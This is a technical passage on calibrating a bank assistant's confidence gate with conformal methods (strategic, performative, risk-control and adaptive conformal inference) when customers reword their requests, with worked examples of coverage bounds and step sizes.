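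### Wordings missing from the list

These results come from calibrating and testing with the same alterations. Csillag and colleagues also tested cases where people search for more or fewer steps than the operator expected. With fewer steps, the guarantee held. With more, it failed in general, so a bank that lists the results of two rewordings has no assurance about a fifth. The exception was when the calibration had already used so many steps that further searching changed little.

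For wordings outside the list, they prove a weaker bound. Let Δ* be how people really alter their requests. Then

$$P\big(Y\in C(\Delta^*(X))\big)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-\inf_{\Delta\in\mathcal D}E_X\big[\mathrm{TV}(\Delta(X),\Delta^*(X))\big].$$

TV, the total variation distance, is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. The penalty is the TV distance between the wordings people use and those from the closest alteration in $\mathcal D$, averaged over requests.

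Suppose the simulator always turns "stop my card" into "block card", but customers always type "block my card". The classifier probably scores these phrases almost identically, yet the two distributions don't overlap, so the distance between them is 1. If every request has a mismatch like this, a 5% target gives a guaranteed coverage of −5%, which is no guarantee. An alteration that always produces the same wording either matches a request exactly or gets the full penalty.

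Csillag and colleagues therefore advise making the alterations random. For example, a simulator might produce "block card" 50% of the time, "pause card" 30% and "stop card" 20%, while customers use these phrases 40%, 30% and 20% of the time and something else the other 10%. The distance is then 0.10, and if it is the same for every request, coverage is at least 85%.

Full sentences vary so much that even a good simulator would rarely match real customers this closely. Matching the distributions of misfit scores would be enough, because a prediction set depends on the wording only through its scores. The bank could use logs to estimate the distance between the simulated and real score distributions, though it would need to do so request by request.

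Randomness also weakens the protection against retries. If each alteration draws a random paraphrase, the main theorem covers one draw per alteration, but not a user who draws a hundred more and picks the most misleading. The bound for unlisted wordings is even narrower because it covers only one wording per request. A fixed list covers any search within it but gives almost no assurance about other wordings.

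### Users who react to the threshold

The main theorem allows alterations to depend on the scoring function but not on the cut-off. Real users do react to the cut-off, because it determines which of their wordings fail. The proof works only if the same rule produces every worst score. If people choose their alterations after the operator has set the cut-off, the new request's worst score comes from a different rule than the calibration requests' worst scores.

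Csillag and colleagues avoid this problem by listing the alterations people would make at every possible cut-off. If customers would shorten their messages under a lenient gate and try synonyms under a strict one, the list includes both. The operator can then finalise the list before calibrating, and the theorem holds whichever cut-off results. However, it is difficult to know how people would react to gates that nobody has deployed.

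Adding wordings to the list can raise a request's worst score, and therefore the cut-off, but never lower either. In the extreme case, 50 of the bank's 999 calibration requests each have a listed wording that makes the classifier certain of a wrong reading. With a 5% target, the cut-off then rises to its maximum and every prediction set contains every reading, so the gate is safe only because it accepts no requests.

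Short of that point, a higher cut-off doesn't always make the gate abstain more. If a request has two possible readings whose probabilities add up to 1, raising a shared cut-off towards 0.5 turns empty sets into single-reading sets, so the gate accepts more requests. Raising it further above 0.5 turns single-reading sets into sets of two, so the gate accepts fewer. Zwart derives this boundary for the general two-label case with separate cut-offs. The bank can also require a minimum confidence without losing the guarantee, since rejecting more wordings cannot create an accepted misunderstanding among the listed ones.

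Calibrating against possible rewordings enlarges the prediction sets less when the classifier is less sensitive to wording. For numerical predictions, Csillag and colleagues prove that the prediction intervals are hardly wider than ordinary ones if the alterations barely change the distribution of scores. The closest evidence for language models comes from Xin and colleagues, who tried using the worst score across six paraphrases instead of the average. When they reworded only the test questions, the worst score gave an average coverage of 93.0%, compared with 90.1% for the average score and a target of 90%. Using the worst score made the prediction sets about 5–15% larger across their tests. The paraphrases were machine-generated and not chosen to mislead the model, so an adversary's list would probably enlarge the sets more.

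Xin and colleagues also generate paraphrases of each new question, which made their system 23 to 83 times slower than scoring the question once. Strategic conformal prediction needs the extra wordings only during calibration, so customers would notice no delay.

Mahrous and Di Pietro object that worst-case sets may be wider than necessary if people respond more mildly than assumed. They consider the approach suitable when the response is unknown and robustness matters most, but prefer to calibrate at the equilibrium if users and the system settle into one.

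### Protection against small perturbations

*Adversarially Robust Conformal Prediction* (Gendler, Weng and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method that also calibrates for the worst case, but over every sufficiently small change to the input. The typical threat is noise too slight to see in an image. *One Sample is Enough to Make Conformal Prediction Robust* (2025) represents this threat as a ball of fixed radius around the original image.

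Gendler and colleagues smooth the misfit score by averaging over random noise added to the input. With noise of scale σ, an input change of size ε can raise the smoothed score by at most ε/σ. *Provably Robust Conformal Prediction with Improved Efficiency* (2024) explains that adding this amount to the cut-off compensates for the worst possible change. The higher cut-off can make prediction sets too large to be useful. *Verifiably Robust Conformal Prediction* (2024) reports that a corrected version of the method often produced trivial prediction sets, and that methods based on this kind of smoothing work for only one measure of distance.

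Unlike a list, such a guarantee covers small changes that nobody has thought of. But the size of a change in wording is a poor guide to how much the meaning changes. "Cancel my card" and "don't cancel my card" differ by one word and ask for opposite things. "Freeze it until Monday" and "I've mislaid my card, please pause it over the weekend" ask for much the same thing, though they share almost no words. A guarantee broad enough to cover both freeze requests would probably cover requests to cancel as well.

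A list is also easier to check. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) points out that a robust version of conformal risk control needs the worst loss over all permitted changes to each calibration case, and that finding it is a hard certification problem. With 20 listed wordings for each of 999 requests, the bank can find each request's worst loss by running its classifier about 20,000 times in total.

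## Recalibrating after users have reacted

Worst-case calibration requires a bank to guess how customers will reword their requests. The bank could instead deploy a gate, wait for customers to react, and calibrate on the requests they then send. But calibration would usually produce a new threshold, and customers may react to that too. The approach works only if these adjustments become smaller over time.

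### Rules that suit the data they produce

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out the general theory. It calls a prediction performative if acting on it changes the data it is supposed to predict. For example, a bank that considers an applicant risky charges more interest, which makes default more likely. Sometimes people change a model's inputs without changing the outcome. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) gives the example of a family that buys books after learning that a model uses the number of books at home to predict a child's success at school. Rewording a request is closer to this second case.

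A rule is performatively stable if it is the best rule for the data that result from using it. Retraining on those data would return the same rule, so the operator has no reason to change it. A gate's threshold is stable if calibrating on the requests customers send under it gives the same threshold again.

Suppose a bank starts with a threshold of 0.60 and recalibrates it to 0.70 after customers react. If each later adjustment is half as large as the one before, the threshold moves to 0.75, then 0.775, and approaches a stable value of 0.80. But if each adjustment is 1.2 times as large as the one before, the threshold moves from 0.70 to 0.82, then 0.964, and the next step would take it above 1, where the gate would reject everything.

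Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable rule when people's reactions are weak enough. The condition is ε < γ/β, where ε is the largest shift in the data per unit change in the rule, β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes, and γ is the loss's minimum curvature. The shift is measured by how far probability has to move (the earth mover's distance). For squared error, β and γ are equal, so the condition is ε < 1.

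Without such a limit, there may be no stable rule. In one example, the outcome is 0 whenever the prediction is at least 1/2, and 1 otherwise, so retraining makes the prediction alternate between 1 and 0 forever. A gate could behave similarly if customers wrote carefully under a strict threshold and carelessly under a lenient one. Calibration would then loosen the gate after a careful month and tighten it after a careless one.

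A stable rule also isn't necessarily the one with the lowest error. Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a coin whose chance of landing heads depends partly on the prediction. In one version, that chance is 70% plus a tenth of the amount by which the prediction exceeds 50%. The stable prediction is 72.2%, which is calibrated because the coin then lands heads 72.2% of the time. The prediction with the lowest squared error is 75%, which is miscalibrated because the true chance is then 72.5%. Its error is slightly lower than the stable prediction's because raising the chance of heads makes the outcome less uncertain.

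### How strongly requests respond

Mahrous and Di Pietro combine this theory with conformal prediction. They measure the strength of the reaction by a sensitivity L, the largest change in the request distribution per unit change in the rule:

$$\mathrm{TV}\big(D(f),D(g)\big)\le L\,d(f,g).$$

Here D(f) is the distribution of requests under rule f, d is the distance between two rules, and TV is the total variation distance from the previous section. If L is 0.5 and the bank raises its threshold by 0.10, the probability of any event can change by at most 5 percentage points, including the probability that the gate accepts a misunderstood request.

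Mahrous and Di Pietro calculate L for a bank that lends to applicants whose credit score reaches a threshold. Changing the threshold affects only applicants with scores between the old and new values. If a loan changes an applicant's chance of repaying by λ, and B is the highest density of scores, then L = λB.

We can adapt the same reasoning to a confidence gate. Let λ be the share of rejected customers who reword, and B the highest density of confidence scores on a scale from 0 to 1. Raising the threshold by 0.01 makes the gate reject at most another 0.01 × B of requests, and a share λ of those customers reword, so L is again λB. Suppose half of all requests score between 0.65 and 0.85, spread evenly, and the density is lower elsewhere. Then B is 2.5. If 23% of rejected customers reword, which is the upper estimate from the Taiwanese bank, L is about 0.58. If half reword, L is 1.25.

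Anything that makes rewording easier therefore raises L, and so does placing the threshold where many requests score. The adaptation also leaves out learning. If customers tell each other which phrases pass, changing the threshold also affects first attempts, including those far from the threshold, and L is higher than λB.

Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest estimating L from pilot deployments. The bank might use a threshold of 0.70 for one group of customers and 0.80 for another. If 4% of the first group's requests contain "block card" and 9% of the second group's do, L is at least 0.5 (a 5-point difference for a threshold change of 0.10). But L is a maximum over all events and all pairs of thresholds, so a pilot can more easily show that it is high than that it is low. Customers in the two groups might also share tips, which would make the difference look smaller.

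### From a nearby rule to the stable one

The main positive result is a coverage transfer theorem. Suppose repeated retraining has produced a rule f̂ within distance ε of the stable rule f\* (this ε is a distance between rules, not the sensitivity above). The operator deploys f̂, collects a fresh calibration set, and calculates the conformal cut-off. The proof then has two steps:

1. The calibration requests and a new request all come from D(f̂), so the prediction set contains the true reading with probability at least 1 − α.
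2. If the new request came from D(f\*) instead, the probability of any event would differ by at most the total variation distance between D(f̂) and D(f\*), which is at most Lε.

Together these give

$$P_{D(f^*)}(Y\in C)\ \ge\ 1-\alpha-L\varepsilon .$$

With a 5% target, L = 0.5 and a rule within 0.04 of the stable one, coverage at equilibrium is at least 93%. The operator must collect the calibration set after fixing f̂, or the first step fails. In a simulation with 2,000 calibration cases, coverage stayed above this bound, and when Lε was small, coverage depended almost entirely on it.

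This theorem, like the main theorem of strategic conformal prediction, assumes that people react to the classifier but not to the threshold. At a gate they may react to both. The second step of the proof can be extended to cover reactions to the threshold. If the last calibration moves the threshold by a distance *d* on average, people's reaction to the move adds at most L*d* to the error rate. With L = 0.5, moving the threshold by 0.10 could raise a 5% error rate to 10%, while moving it by 0.01 would add at most half a percentage point. The guarantee is therefore most useful once calibration has almost stopped changing the threshold.

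Mahrous and Di Pietro tested their method on real credit records with simulated applicants who altered their data to get a better prediction. Ordinary conformal prediction, calibrated on the unaltered records, fell well below the 90% coverage target as manipulation became stronger. Their method stayed close to 90% throughout, but its prediction intervals were markedly wider when manipulation was strong. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of approaching equilibrium from the benefit of using recent data, because the ordinary method used only old records. A bank that recalibrated the ordinary method every month might have closed part of the gap.

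### The price of feedback

Feedback also increases the data needed. A small error in the estimated rule changes people's behaviour by up to L times that error, which shifts the next estimate, and so on. The total error can reach 1 + L + L² + ... = 1/(1 − L) times the original. Statistical error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so compensating takes about 1/(1 − L)² times as much data. Mahrous and Di Pietro prove that no informative method can do better in general, apart from constants and logarithmic factors. Their retraining method matches this rate if the loss is well behaved. Without that assumption, the multiple can be as high as 1/(1 − L)³.

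The number of deployments may be a bigger obstacle. Their method retrains for several rounds, averages the rules from several more rounds, and then calibrates the average on fresh data. The last column below shows the number of rounds their formula gives for a total of 10,000 requests, assuming squared error or a similarly well-behaved loss.

| Sensitivity L | Data needed, relative to no feedback | Deployments |
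|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 times | 29 |
| 0.7 | 11 times | 53 |
| 0.9 | 100 times | 177 |

At one deployment a month, 29 deployments of about 345 requests each take more than two years. The data multiples are approximate as well. In a simulation with L between 0 and 0.7, the sample size needed to keep excess error below 2 percentage points was roughly 107/(1 − L)² + 97. This gives about 204 cases without feedback (L = 0) and 525 at L = 0.5, which is 2.6 times as many rather than 4 times.

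### When L is 1 or more

Mahrous and Di Pietro also show that if L is 1 or more, no method using a fixed amount of data can guarantee both valid coverage at equilibrium and prediction sets that ever exclude anything. They prove this by constructing two environments that look almost identical but have opposite equilibria.

For example, suppose customers gradually adopt whatever meaning the assistant seems to give the phrase "block card". In one environment, the share of customers who use it to mean cancelling a card is always 0.05 percentage points higher than the assistant's current estimate, until the share reaches 99.95%. In the other, the share is always 0.05 points lower than the estimate, until it reaches 0.05%. If the assistant's estimate is 50%, the two environments differ by 0.1 points. A sample of 1,000 requests has a random error of about 1.6 points, so the bank cannot tell the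 environments apart.

At equilibrium, however, nearly everyone who types "block card" wants to cancel in the first environment and to freeze in the second. A prediction set with only one reading would be right in one environment and almost always wrong in the other. The bank therefore has to keep both readings, and a gate that needs a single reading would abstain. More data would distinguish these two environments, but for any sample size, another pair differs too little to tell apart.

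Mahrous and Di Pietro ran their own method on such pairs, making the difference smaller as the sample grew. With 500 cases, it failed about 74% of the time, either by missing the target or by returning every label. With 5,000 or more, it failed every time, almost always by returning every label.

The theorem rules out a method that works in every environment with such feedback, but it doesn't show that a particular gate will fail. L is only an upper limit, so environments where nobody reacts also satisfy a limit of 1. Harmless changes can also make L high. If customers start adding "please" after a rejection, the distribution of wordings changes a great deal, even if the assistant interprets every request as before. A bank that knows more about its customers may be able to rule out the environments where its method would fail. Worst-case calibration, for instance, avoids the problem by assuming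 a known list of wordings.

The value of 1 also depends on how the operator measures distance between rules. In the proof, the rule is a predicted probability, so it has the same unit as the outcome, but a gate's threshold has no such natural unit. If the bank expressed the threshold on a scale from 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 1, L would be 100 times smaller, even though customers behaved the same way. So L = 1 is not a precise limit for a gate. Checking whether each recalibration moves the threshold less than the previous one did would be more informative.

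If feedback is too strong, Mahrous and Di Pietro suggest reducing it by limiting how strongly the predictor changes decisions, since more data will not help. For example, a bank might ask for confirmation when a score is close to the threshold, so that a small difference in the score no longer decides between action and refusal.

### Loosening the gate in small steps

A bank can also avoid searching for an equilibrium by starting with a gate that rejects everything and relaxing it gradually. This is the approach of Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Risk Control*. In each round, the operator collects requests under the current threshold and calculates how often a lower threshold *t* would have led to an error. The next threshold is the lowest *t* for which

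$$\hat R(t)+c+\tau\,(t_{\text{current}}-t)\le\alpha .$$

The first term is the error rate measured at *t* on the current requests, and *c* is a margin for sampling error. The last term is a margin for customers' reaction to the change, and this margin grows with the size of the step. The table gives an invented example with a 5% target for the joint error rate, c = 1% and τ = 0.5.

| Round | Threshold | Measured error | Sampling margin | Reaction margin | Total |
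|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 to 0.94 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 2 | 0.94 to 0.90 | 2% | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.90 to 0.88 | 3% | 1% | 1% | 5% |

The procedure stops when a step is no larger than a chosen minimum, here 0.02. With probability 1 − δ, every threshold deployed along the way has a true error rate of at most α. The final threshold is also not too cautious, because its error rate is at least α − Δα, where

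$$\Delta\alpha=2\tau\times\text{minimum step}+2c .$$

In the example, Δα is 4 points, so the final error rate is between 1% and 5%. The bank would need about 5,000 labelled requests per round to get a sampling margin of 1 point with 95% confidence over as many as 50 rounds.

The guarantee requires a loss that never rises with the threshold, so it covers the joint error rate but not the selective one. The loss must also change continuously with the threshold, so Li, Chen and colleagues smooth yes-or-no decisions over a very narrow range of scores. τ must be at least as large as the true sensitivity, which they measure by how much the distribution of losses changes per unit change in the threshold. A customer who adds "please" without affecting the reading doesn't affect this measure. But the bank still has to choose τ from what it knows about its customers, and the guarantee fails if τ is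 too low.

Starting with a strict gate makes the logs more useful because customers try at least as many wordings as they would under a looser one. If they otherwise behave the same way, staff can replay each session to see which wording would have passed first under a looser gate. But the guarantee would apply only to separate attempts, because the loss for a whole session can rise with the threshold, as in the "pause my card" example.

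The main experiment closely resembles a confidence gate. A model automatically approved credit applicants with a low predicted risk of serious late payment and referred the rest to a human. Simulated applicants reduced their predicted risk by up to 0.3 if that was enough to get them approved automatically. An automatic approval counted as an error if the applicant later fell seriously behind on payments. The target joint error rate was 30%, with Δα = 8.2 points, δ = 10% and 2,000 cases per round.

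The researchers calculated that the sensitivity was at most 1.38. In 1,000 runs per setting, the final error rate almost never left the permitted range when τ was 1 or 2. The failure rate exceeded 10% only when τ fell to somewhere between 0.5 and 0.2, so the calculated sensitivity was probably higher than necessary. But the target was lenient, because approving everybody would have given an error rate of about 43%, the share of applicants in this sample who fell seriously behind.

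A second experiment limited the average of the worst 10% of losses, which could suit a bank that worries more about a few very costly mistakes than about the total number of mistakes. It used 10,000 cases per round and the full dataset, in which 6.4% of applicants fell seriously behind. All runs with a large enough τ ended within the permitted range, though the range was wide (13% to 25%).

### Every deployment or only the last

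Mahrous and Di Pietro's guarantee applies only at equilibrium, not to the rules deployed before then. In the example where the threshold rose from 0.60 towards 0.80, the gate would have been too lenient at every step, accepting more misunderstandings than the target allowed until the threshold had nearly settled. With performative risk control, the bank starts with a strict threshold and loosens it, so the early drawback is unnecessary rejections. This approach seems better when an action is hard to undo.

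Performative risk control also doesn't require the sensitivity to be below 1. If customers react more strongly, the bank can take smaller steps. With τ = 5 instead of 0.5, the minimum step in the example would shrink from 0.02 to 0.002, which allows up to 500 rounds and requires a slightly larger sample in each. This is consistent with the impossibility theorem, because the bank needs a valid guarantee only at the threshold it has deployed, not at a distant equilibrium it has never observed. The bank also starts from a safe threshold and changes only the threshold, not the classifier. With too little data, though, the procedure may return the starting threshold, which rejects everything.

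Mahrous and Di Pietro object that controlling an average loss doesn't in general ensure that prediction sets contain the truth. This matters little for a gate, because the bank can define the loss as an accepted misunderstanding, and the procedure then controls the joint error rate directly.

*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) also aims for a guarantee in every round, but for a system that keeps changing how it chooses its actions. The method gives each past case a weight based on how probable the system's successive policies made it, and adds a margin for the worst underestimate among all the candidate policies. It doesn't require the loss to fall steadily as the policy becomes more cautious. But the guarantee is only approximate for a finite number of rounds, and it assumes that incoming requests are independent draws from one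 fixed distribution. The method could help a bank that changes its rule for when its assistant asks a clarifying question, but it doesn't cover customers who change their wording in response.

### Do users settle down?

All the equilibrium results assume that customers eventually stop changing their behaviour. Perdomo and colleagues make the stronger assumption that deploying the same rule at two different times produces the same data. A confidence gate would probably violate this, because customers in the second year know phrases they did not know in the first.

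*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) models populations whose response depends on their past behaviour as well as the current rule. In one of its models, some groups learn about a new rule later than others. In another, a fixed share of the remaining adjustment happens in each round. If that share is 30% a month, 70% of the adjustment remains after one month and 12% after six. A bank that recalibrated after a month would mostly measure how customers behaved under the old threshold.

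Such delays can also prevent convergence. Brown and colleagues give an example in which next month's data depend on the current rule and on last month's data, each with strength ε. Retraining sets the rule equal to last month's data, so the two effects add up to 2ε. Retraining therefore converges only if ε is below 1/2, whereas it would converge for any ε below 1 if the data did not also depend directly on last month's data.

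One proposed remedy is to keep the same rule until people have adapted to it, then retrain. This takes longer but doesn't require more retraining. *State Dependent Performative Prediction with Stochastic Approximation* (2021) points out that a loan applicant may need months to build a credit history after a classifier changes. Learning a new phrase takes much less time, but customers who rarely contact the bank may be slow to hear about it.

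Slow learning is also a problem for performative risk control, because the reaction margin covers only the latest step. Suppose the bank loosens its gate every month and customers take six months to react fully. After several steps, the measured error rate doesn't reflect most of the customers' reactions to the earlier steps. Those delayed reactions could together exceed the margin, even if τ is large enough for each step on its own.

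Thresholds add a further difficulty, because behaviour can change abruptly at the cut-off. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, cite public schools in Wisconsin that gave extra help to students whose predicted chance of graduating fell below a cut-off. Actual graduation rates jumped at that point. With jumps like this, there may be no single stable rule, and even when one exists, finding it can be computationally infeasible.

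Farina and Perdomo show that the operator can still achieve stability by choosing at random among the rules produced by a no-regret algorithm, a learning method whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed rule in hindsight. The result holds however people respond, and it extends to responses that depend on past rules. To apply it, a bank would handle each request with a threshold drawn at random from those it had used before. However, stability here means only that no fixed threshold would have had a lower average loss on the same requests. It doesn't keep the rate of accepted misunderstandings below 5%.

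Whether users stop changing how they phrase requests probably depends on who they are. The Taiwanese bank's customers, for example, probably used its chatbot too rarely to learn much about it. As new customers replaced old ones, the mix of requests could have stayed fairly steady. People who use an assistant daily at work have more chances to learn and to share wordings, so their behaviour may keep changing for longer. An adversary has no reason to stop trying new wordings while some untested ones might pass.

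The system also has to stay the same long enough to reach equilibrium. A new language model can change the score of every wording, including those that customers have learned, and the process then starts again. If the bank replaces its model once a year and recalibrates monthly, it cannot complete even the 29 deployments in the table above. It could move in small steps from a strict threshold after each replacement, or use a method that adjusts the gate continually and needs no equilibrium.

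## Adjusting the gate after every error

Unlike the methods so far, adaptive conformal inference (ACI) needs no advance knowledge of users, including which wordings they might try or how strongly they react to a new threshold. It tightens the gate after every error and loosens it slightly after every request without one, so it adjusts to whatever users do. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift* (Gibbs and Candès, 2021) introduced ACI for prediction sets, but the same update works for a confidence gate. Its guarantee covers the average error rate over a long stream of requests, not each request, which is why *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) describes it as weaker than the usual guarantee.

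### How the level moves

The bank's calibration rule turns a target error rate into a threshold. With 999 calibration requests, a 5% target allows 49 accepted misunderstandings among them, and a 3.1% target allows 30. ACI keeps the rule but varies the target it uses. Let α be the error rate the bank really wants and α_t the working level for request *t*. After each request,

$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma\,(\alpha-\text{err}_t),$$

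where err_t is 1 if the gate accepted a request that the assistant misread, and 0 otherwise. The step size γ controls how fast the level moves. At a level of zero or below, the gate rejects everything.

Suppose α and the starting level α₁ are both 0.05, and γ is 0.02. An error lowers the level by 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019, and a request without an error raises it by 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001. The table shows three errors in a row.

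| | Level | Calibration errors allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.050 | 49 |
| After one error | 0.031 | 30 |
| After two | 0.012 | 11 |
| After three | −0.007 | Gate rejects everything |

A rejected request counts as no error, so the level keeps rising while the gate is closed. In this case, the gate rejects eight requests and then reopens at its strictest setting.

### Why the average holds for any sequence

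When we add up the updates for *T* requests, all the levels in between cancel. If *E* is the number of errors, what remains is

$$\alpha_{T+1}=\alpha_1+\gamma(\alpha T-E),\qquad\text{so}\qquad E=\alpha T+\frac{\alpha_1-\alpha_{T+1}}{\gamma}.$$

The number of errors can therefore exceed αT only if the level has fallen, and the level cannot fall far. Once it reaches zero, the gate accepts nothing and the level rises. The only way to get below zero is a single error made from just above it, which costs less than γ. The level therefore stays above −γ, and

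$$E\le\alpha T+\frac{\alpha_1+\gamma}{\gamma}.$$

With the numbers above, that is 50 + 3.5 = 53.5 accepted misunderstandings in 1,000 requests. The extra 3.5 doesn't grow with *T*, so it adds less to the error rate as *T* increases.

Gibbs and Candès prove a two-sided version for prediction sets. A level above 1 produces an empty set, which always misses the truth, so the level has to come down. The long-run error rate then approaches α from both sides. For a gate, only the upper limit holds, because a gate that accepts everything may still make no errors.

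The proof doesn't use probability. Requests may depend on each other, on earlier refusals and on the current level, and an adversary who knows the whole procedure may choose them. The proof assumes only that a gate at level zero makes no errors, not that a stricter gate makes fewer. The bank can therefore treat a whole session as one round, however many times the customer rewords her request. This avoids the problem with "pause my card", where a higher threshold turned a success into an error.

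*Conformal Decision Theory* (Lekeufack, Angelopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proves the same kind of bound for decisions in general, and the gate's bound is a special case of it. The paper also covers systems that need several steps to become safe, such as a robot that cannot change course at once when people walk towards it.

Gibbs and Candès tested ACI on forecasts of stock volatility with a 90% coverage target. They show results for four of twelve stocks, chosen because a fixed level clearly failed on them. For Fannie Mae, the fixed level failed during the 2008 financial crisis, while ACI's coverage stayed within the range expected by chance. They also replayed the 2020 US election night, with about 3,000 counties reporting by time zone. The fixed level lost coverage whenever a new time zone began reporting, but ACI did not. These tests show that ACI maintains coverage under drift, but neither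 involves people trying to get past a gate, so the evidence for users who adapt comes from the proof.

### What the bank has to find out

Because rejections count as no error, the bank needs to check only the requests it accepted and doesn't have to work out what rejected customers meant. The limit of 53.5 applies to the errors the bank records, so staff have to find the misunderstandings among accepted requests. If they miss half, the true number could be about 107.

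The bank also has to find errors quickly. Gibbs and Candès list delayed outcomes as an open problem, and a customer whose card the assistant wrongly cancelled may not complain for days. If the bank learns of each error 100 requests late, an adversary can cause up to 100 more errors before the gate reacts, and the limit on errors in 1,000 requests rises to about 150.

*Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026) studies a system that can choose when to ask for the true label. In its analysis, coverage falls short of the target by at most *N*/*T*, where *N* measures how much worse the system's choices were than the best fixed threshold and *T* is the number of requests. If the target is 95% and *N* is 20 over 1,000 requests, coverage is at least 93%.

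### Credit from quiet periods

The long-run limit on errors still allows many errors in a row. Suppose the gate handles 1,000 requests without an error. The level rises by 0.001 each time, from 0.05 to 1.05, and the gate then accepts everything. Someone then finds a wording that passes at any level above zero and that the assistant always misreads. Each use lowers the level by 0.019, so the wording passes 56 times in a row before the gate closes. The formula allows 56.3 errors in those 1,056 requests, so the guarantee holds throughout.

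Control engineers know this problem as integrator windup. An integrator is the part of a controller that adds up past errors. If the errors stay in one direction for a long time, the total can grow too large, and the controller then responds late when conditions change. *Simple yet Effective Anti-windup Techniques for Amplitude and Rate Saturation* (2026) describes one of the simplest remedies, a limit on the integrator's output, long used in autonomous vehicles and process control.

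The bank can do the same by never letting the level rise above 0.05. The same wording then succeeds three times before the gate closes, however long the quiet period was. The bound still holds because the cap can only lower the level that the update produces. The equation for α_{T+1} becomes an inequality, α_{T+1} ≤ α₁ + γ(αT − E), which gives E ≤ αT + 3.5 as before.

The cap also strengthens the guarantee. Every stretch of requests now begins at a level of at most 0.05, so the limit applies to each stretch separately. Any 100 consecutive requests contain at most 8 errors, whereas the uncapped gate could make 56 errors in a row. However, the capped gate never becomes more lenient than its original calibration, even if customers are easier to understand than those in the calibration set.

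### What a 5% average can hide

Suppose 4% of requests contain the phrase "block card", the assistant misreads all of them, and it makes no other errors. If every 25th request contains the phrase, each error lowers the level by 0.019 and the next 24 requests more than restore it. The gate never tightens for long, and customers who use the phrase get the wrong action every time. Like the earlier averages, this one doesn't limit the error rate for any particular user, topic or wording.

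Errors can also cluster. *Achieving Risk Control in Online Learning Settings* (2022) tracked the number of consecutive misses on real data. With 90% coverage and independent errors, this count would average 1/9. An online method that controlled only long-run coverage had a higher average, so its misses came in longer runs than chance would produce. To address this, the paper applies the same kind of update to the count.

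The method also doesn't guarantee a useful acceptance rate. An adversary could submit the misleading wording each time the gate reopens. The level is then 0.001, the error lowers it to −0.018, and the gate rejects the next 19 requests. This cycle repeats every 20 requests, with one misreading and 19 refusals. The joint error rate is exactly 5%, as guaranteed, but the acceptance rate is also 5%, every accepted request is misread, and the gate refuses every request from other customers.

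Bastani, Gupta and colleagues (2022) point out in *Practical Adversarial Multivalid Conformal Prediction* that a method can reach 95% coverage in a similarly useless way, by returning every label 95% of the time and none the other 5%. In one of their tests, with stock returns presented in order of how badly the model predicted them, ACI met its coverage target by returning the widest possible interval on most days.

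The selective error rate has no limit in the adversary's cycle. The bank could try to control it by moving the level only after accepted requests. By the same sum, the number of errors would then be at most 3.5 more than 5% of *accepted* requests. But the level would no longer rise while the gate was closed, so three errors at the start would close it forever.

Kotte proves a general version of this obstacle. If a system sees outcomes only for accepted requests and the requests can shift in any way, no method can guarantee the selective rate at all times unless it rejects everything. ACI did help in Kotte's experiments with language models when requests drifted gradually. A fixed gate missed its target in 15 of 25 settings, while ACI missed it in one. But in the transfers between datasets, where the fixed gate usually missed the selective target, ACI missed it just as often at each of seven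 step sizes. A monitor that also saw outcomes for rejected requests never exceeded the target. Lee and colleagues instead aim to limit the selective rate over the long run by learning from user ratings.

### Choosing the step size

A larger step makes the gate react faster and reduces how far the error rate can exceed 5%, but makes the gate less steady. The table uses a cap of 0.05.

| Step size γ | Limit on errors in 1,000 requests | Errors in a row that close the gate |
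|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 61 | 11 |
| 0.02 | 53.5 | 3 |
| 0.1 | 51.5 | 1 |

At γ = 0.1, one misread request closes the gate to the next ten customers. A bank would accept that only for requests where an error would be very serious.

Gibbs and Candès model an ideal level that drifts over time and derive a guideline for the step size. The best value in their bound is the square root of twice the average drift per request. If the ideal level moves by 0.0002 per request, that gives √0.0004 = 0.02. The bank wouldn't know the drift in advance, but several later methods adjust the step size as data arrive, including the one in *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022).

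Even if nothing drifts, a fixed step keeps the level moving. Gui, Barber and Ma (2026) work out the downside of this in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*. A perfectly calibrated gate with a 5% chance of error on every request would average 50 errors over 1,000 requests, with a standard deviation of √(0.05 × 0.95 × 1,000), or about 7, so totals of 57 or 60 would be unremarkable. Chance alone can therefore push the total past ACI's limit of 53.5, and to stay within that limit ACI must respond to bad luck as if it were a shift.

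Gui and colleagues consider methods that keep the long-run error rate within κT^(−β) of the target for every possible sequence, where κ is a constant. A larger β means tighter control, and ACI with a fixed step has β = 1. They find that a method with β up to 1/2 can offer this guarantee and still do as well as ordinary conformal prediction, up to a constant factor, when requests are independent draws from one distribution. With β above 1/2, the method must depart from the ideal threshold more and more often.

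Their best method uses ordinary conformal prediction and overrides it only when the error count is about to leave the permitted range. With β = 1/2 and κ = 1/2, that range extends about 16 errors above the expected 50 in 1,000 requests, and 500 above the expected 50,000 in a million. The drawback arises only if both the upper and lower limits are tight. A bank cares only about the upper limit, so in principle it can avoid the drawback by aiming for an error rate slightly below 5%.

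### Anticipating errors

ACI reacts only after something has gone wrong. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, add foresight by borrowing from PID control, a standard way of steering machines. Their method sets the cut-off for prediction sets from three parts:

- The proportional part raises the cut-off after a miss and lowers it slightly otherwise, much like ACI but without going through a level.
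- The integral part responds to the running total of misses above or below target. It can be nearly flat for small totals and very steep for large ones, so it tolerates ordinary bad luck but not a lasting imbalance.
- The derivative part is a second model that forecasts how badly the main model will do next.

The long-run guarantee holds for any forecasting model whose output stays within a fixed range, although poor forecasts can make the sets larger than necessary.

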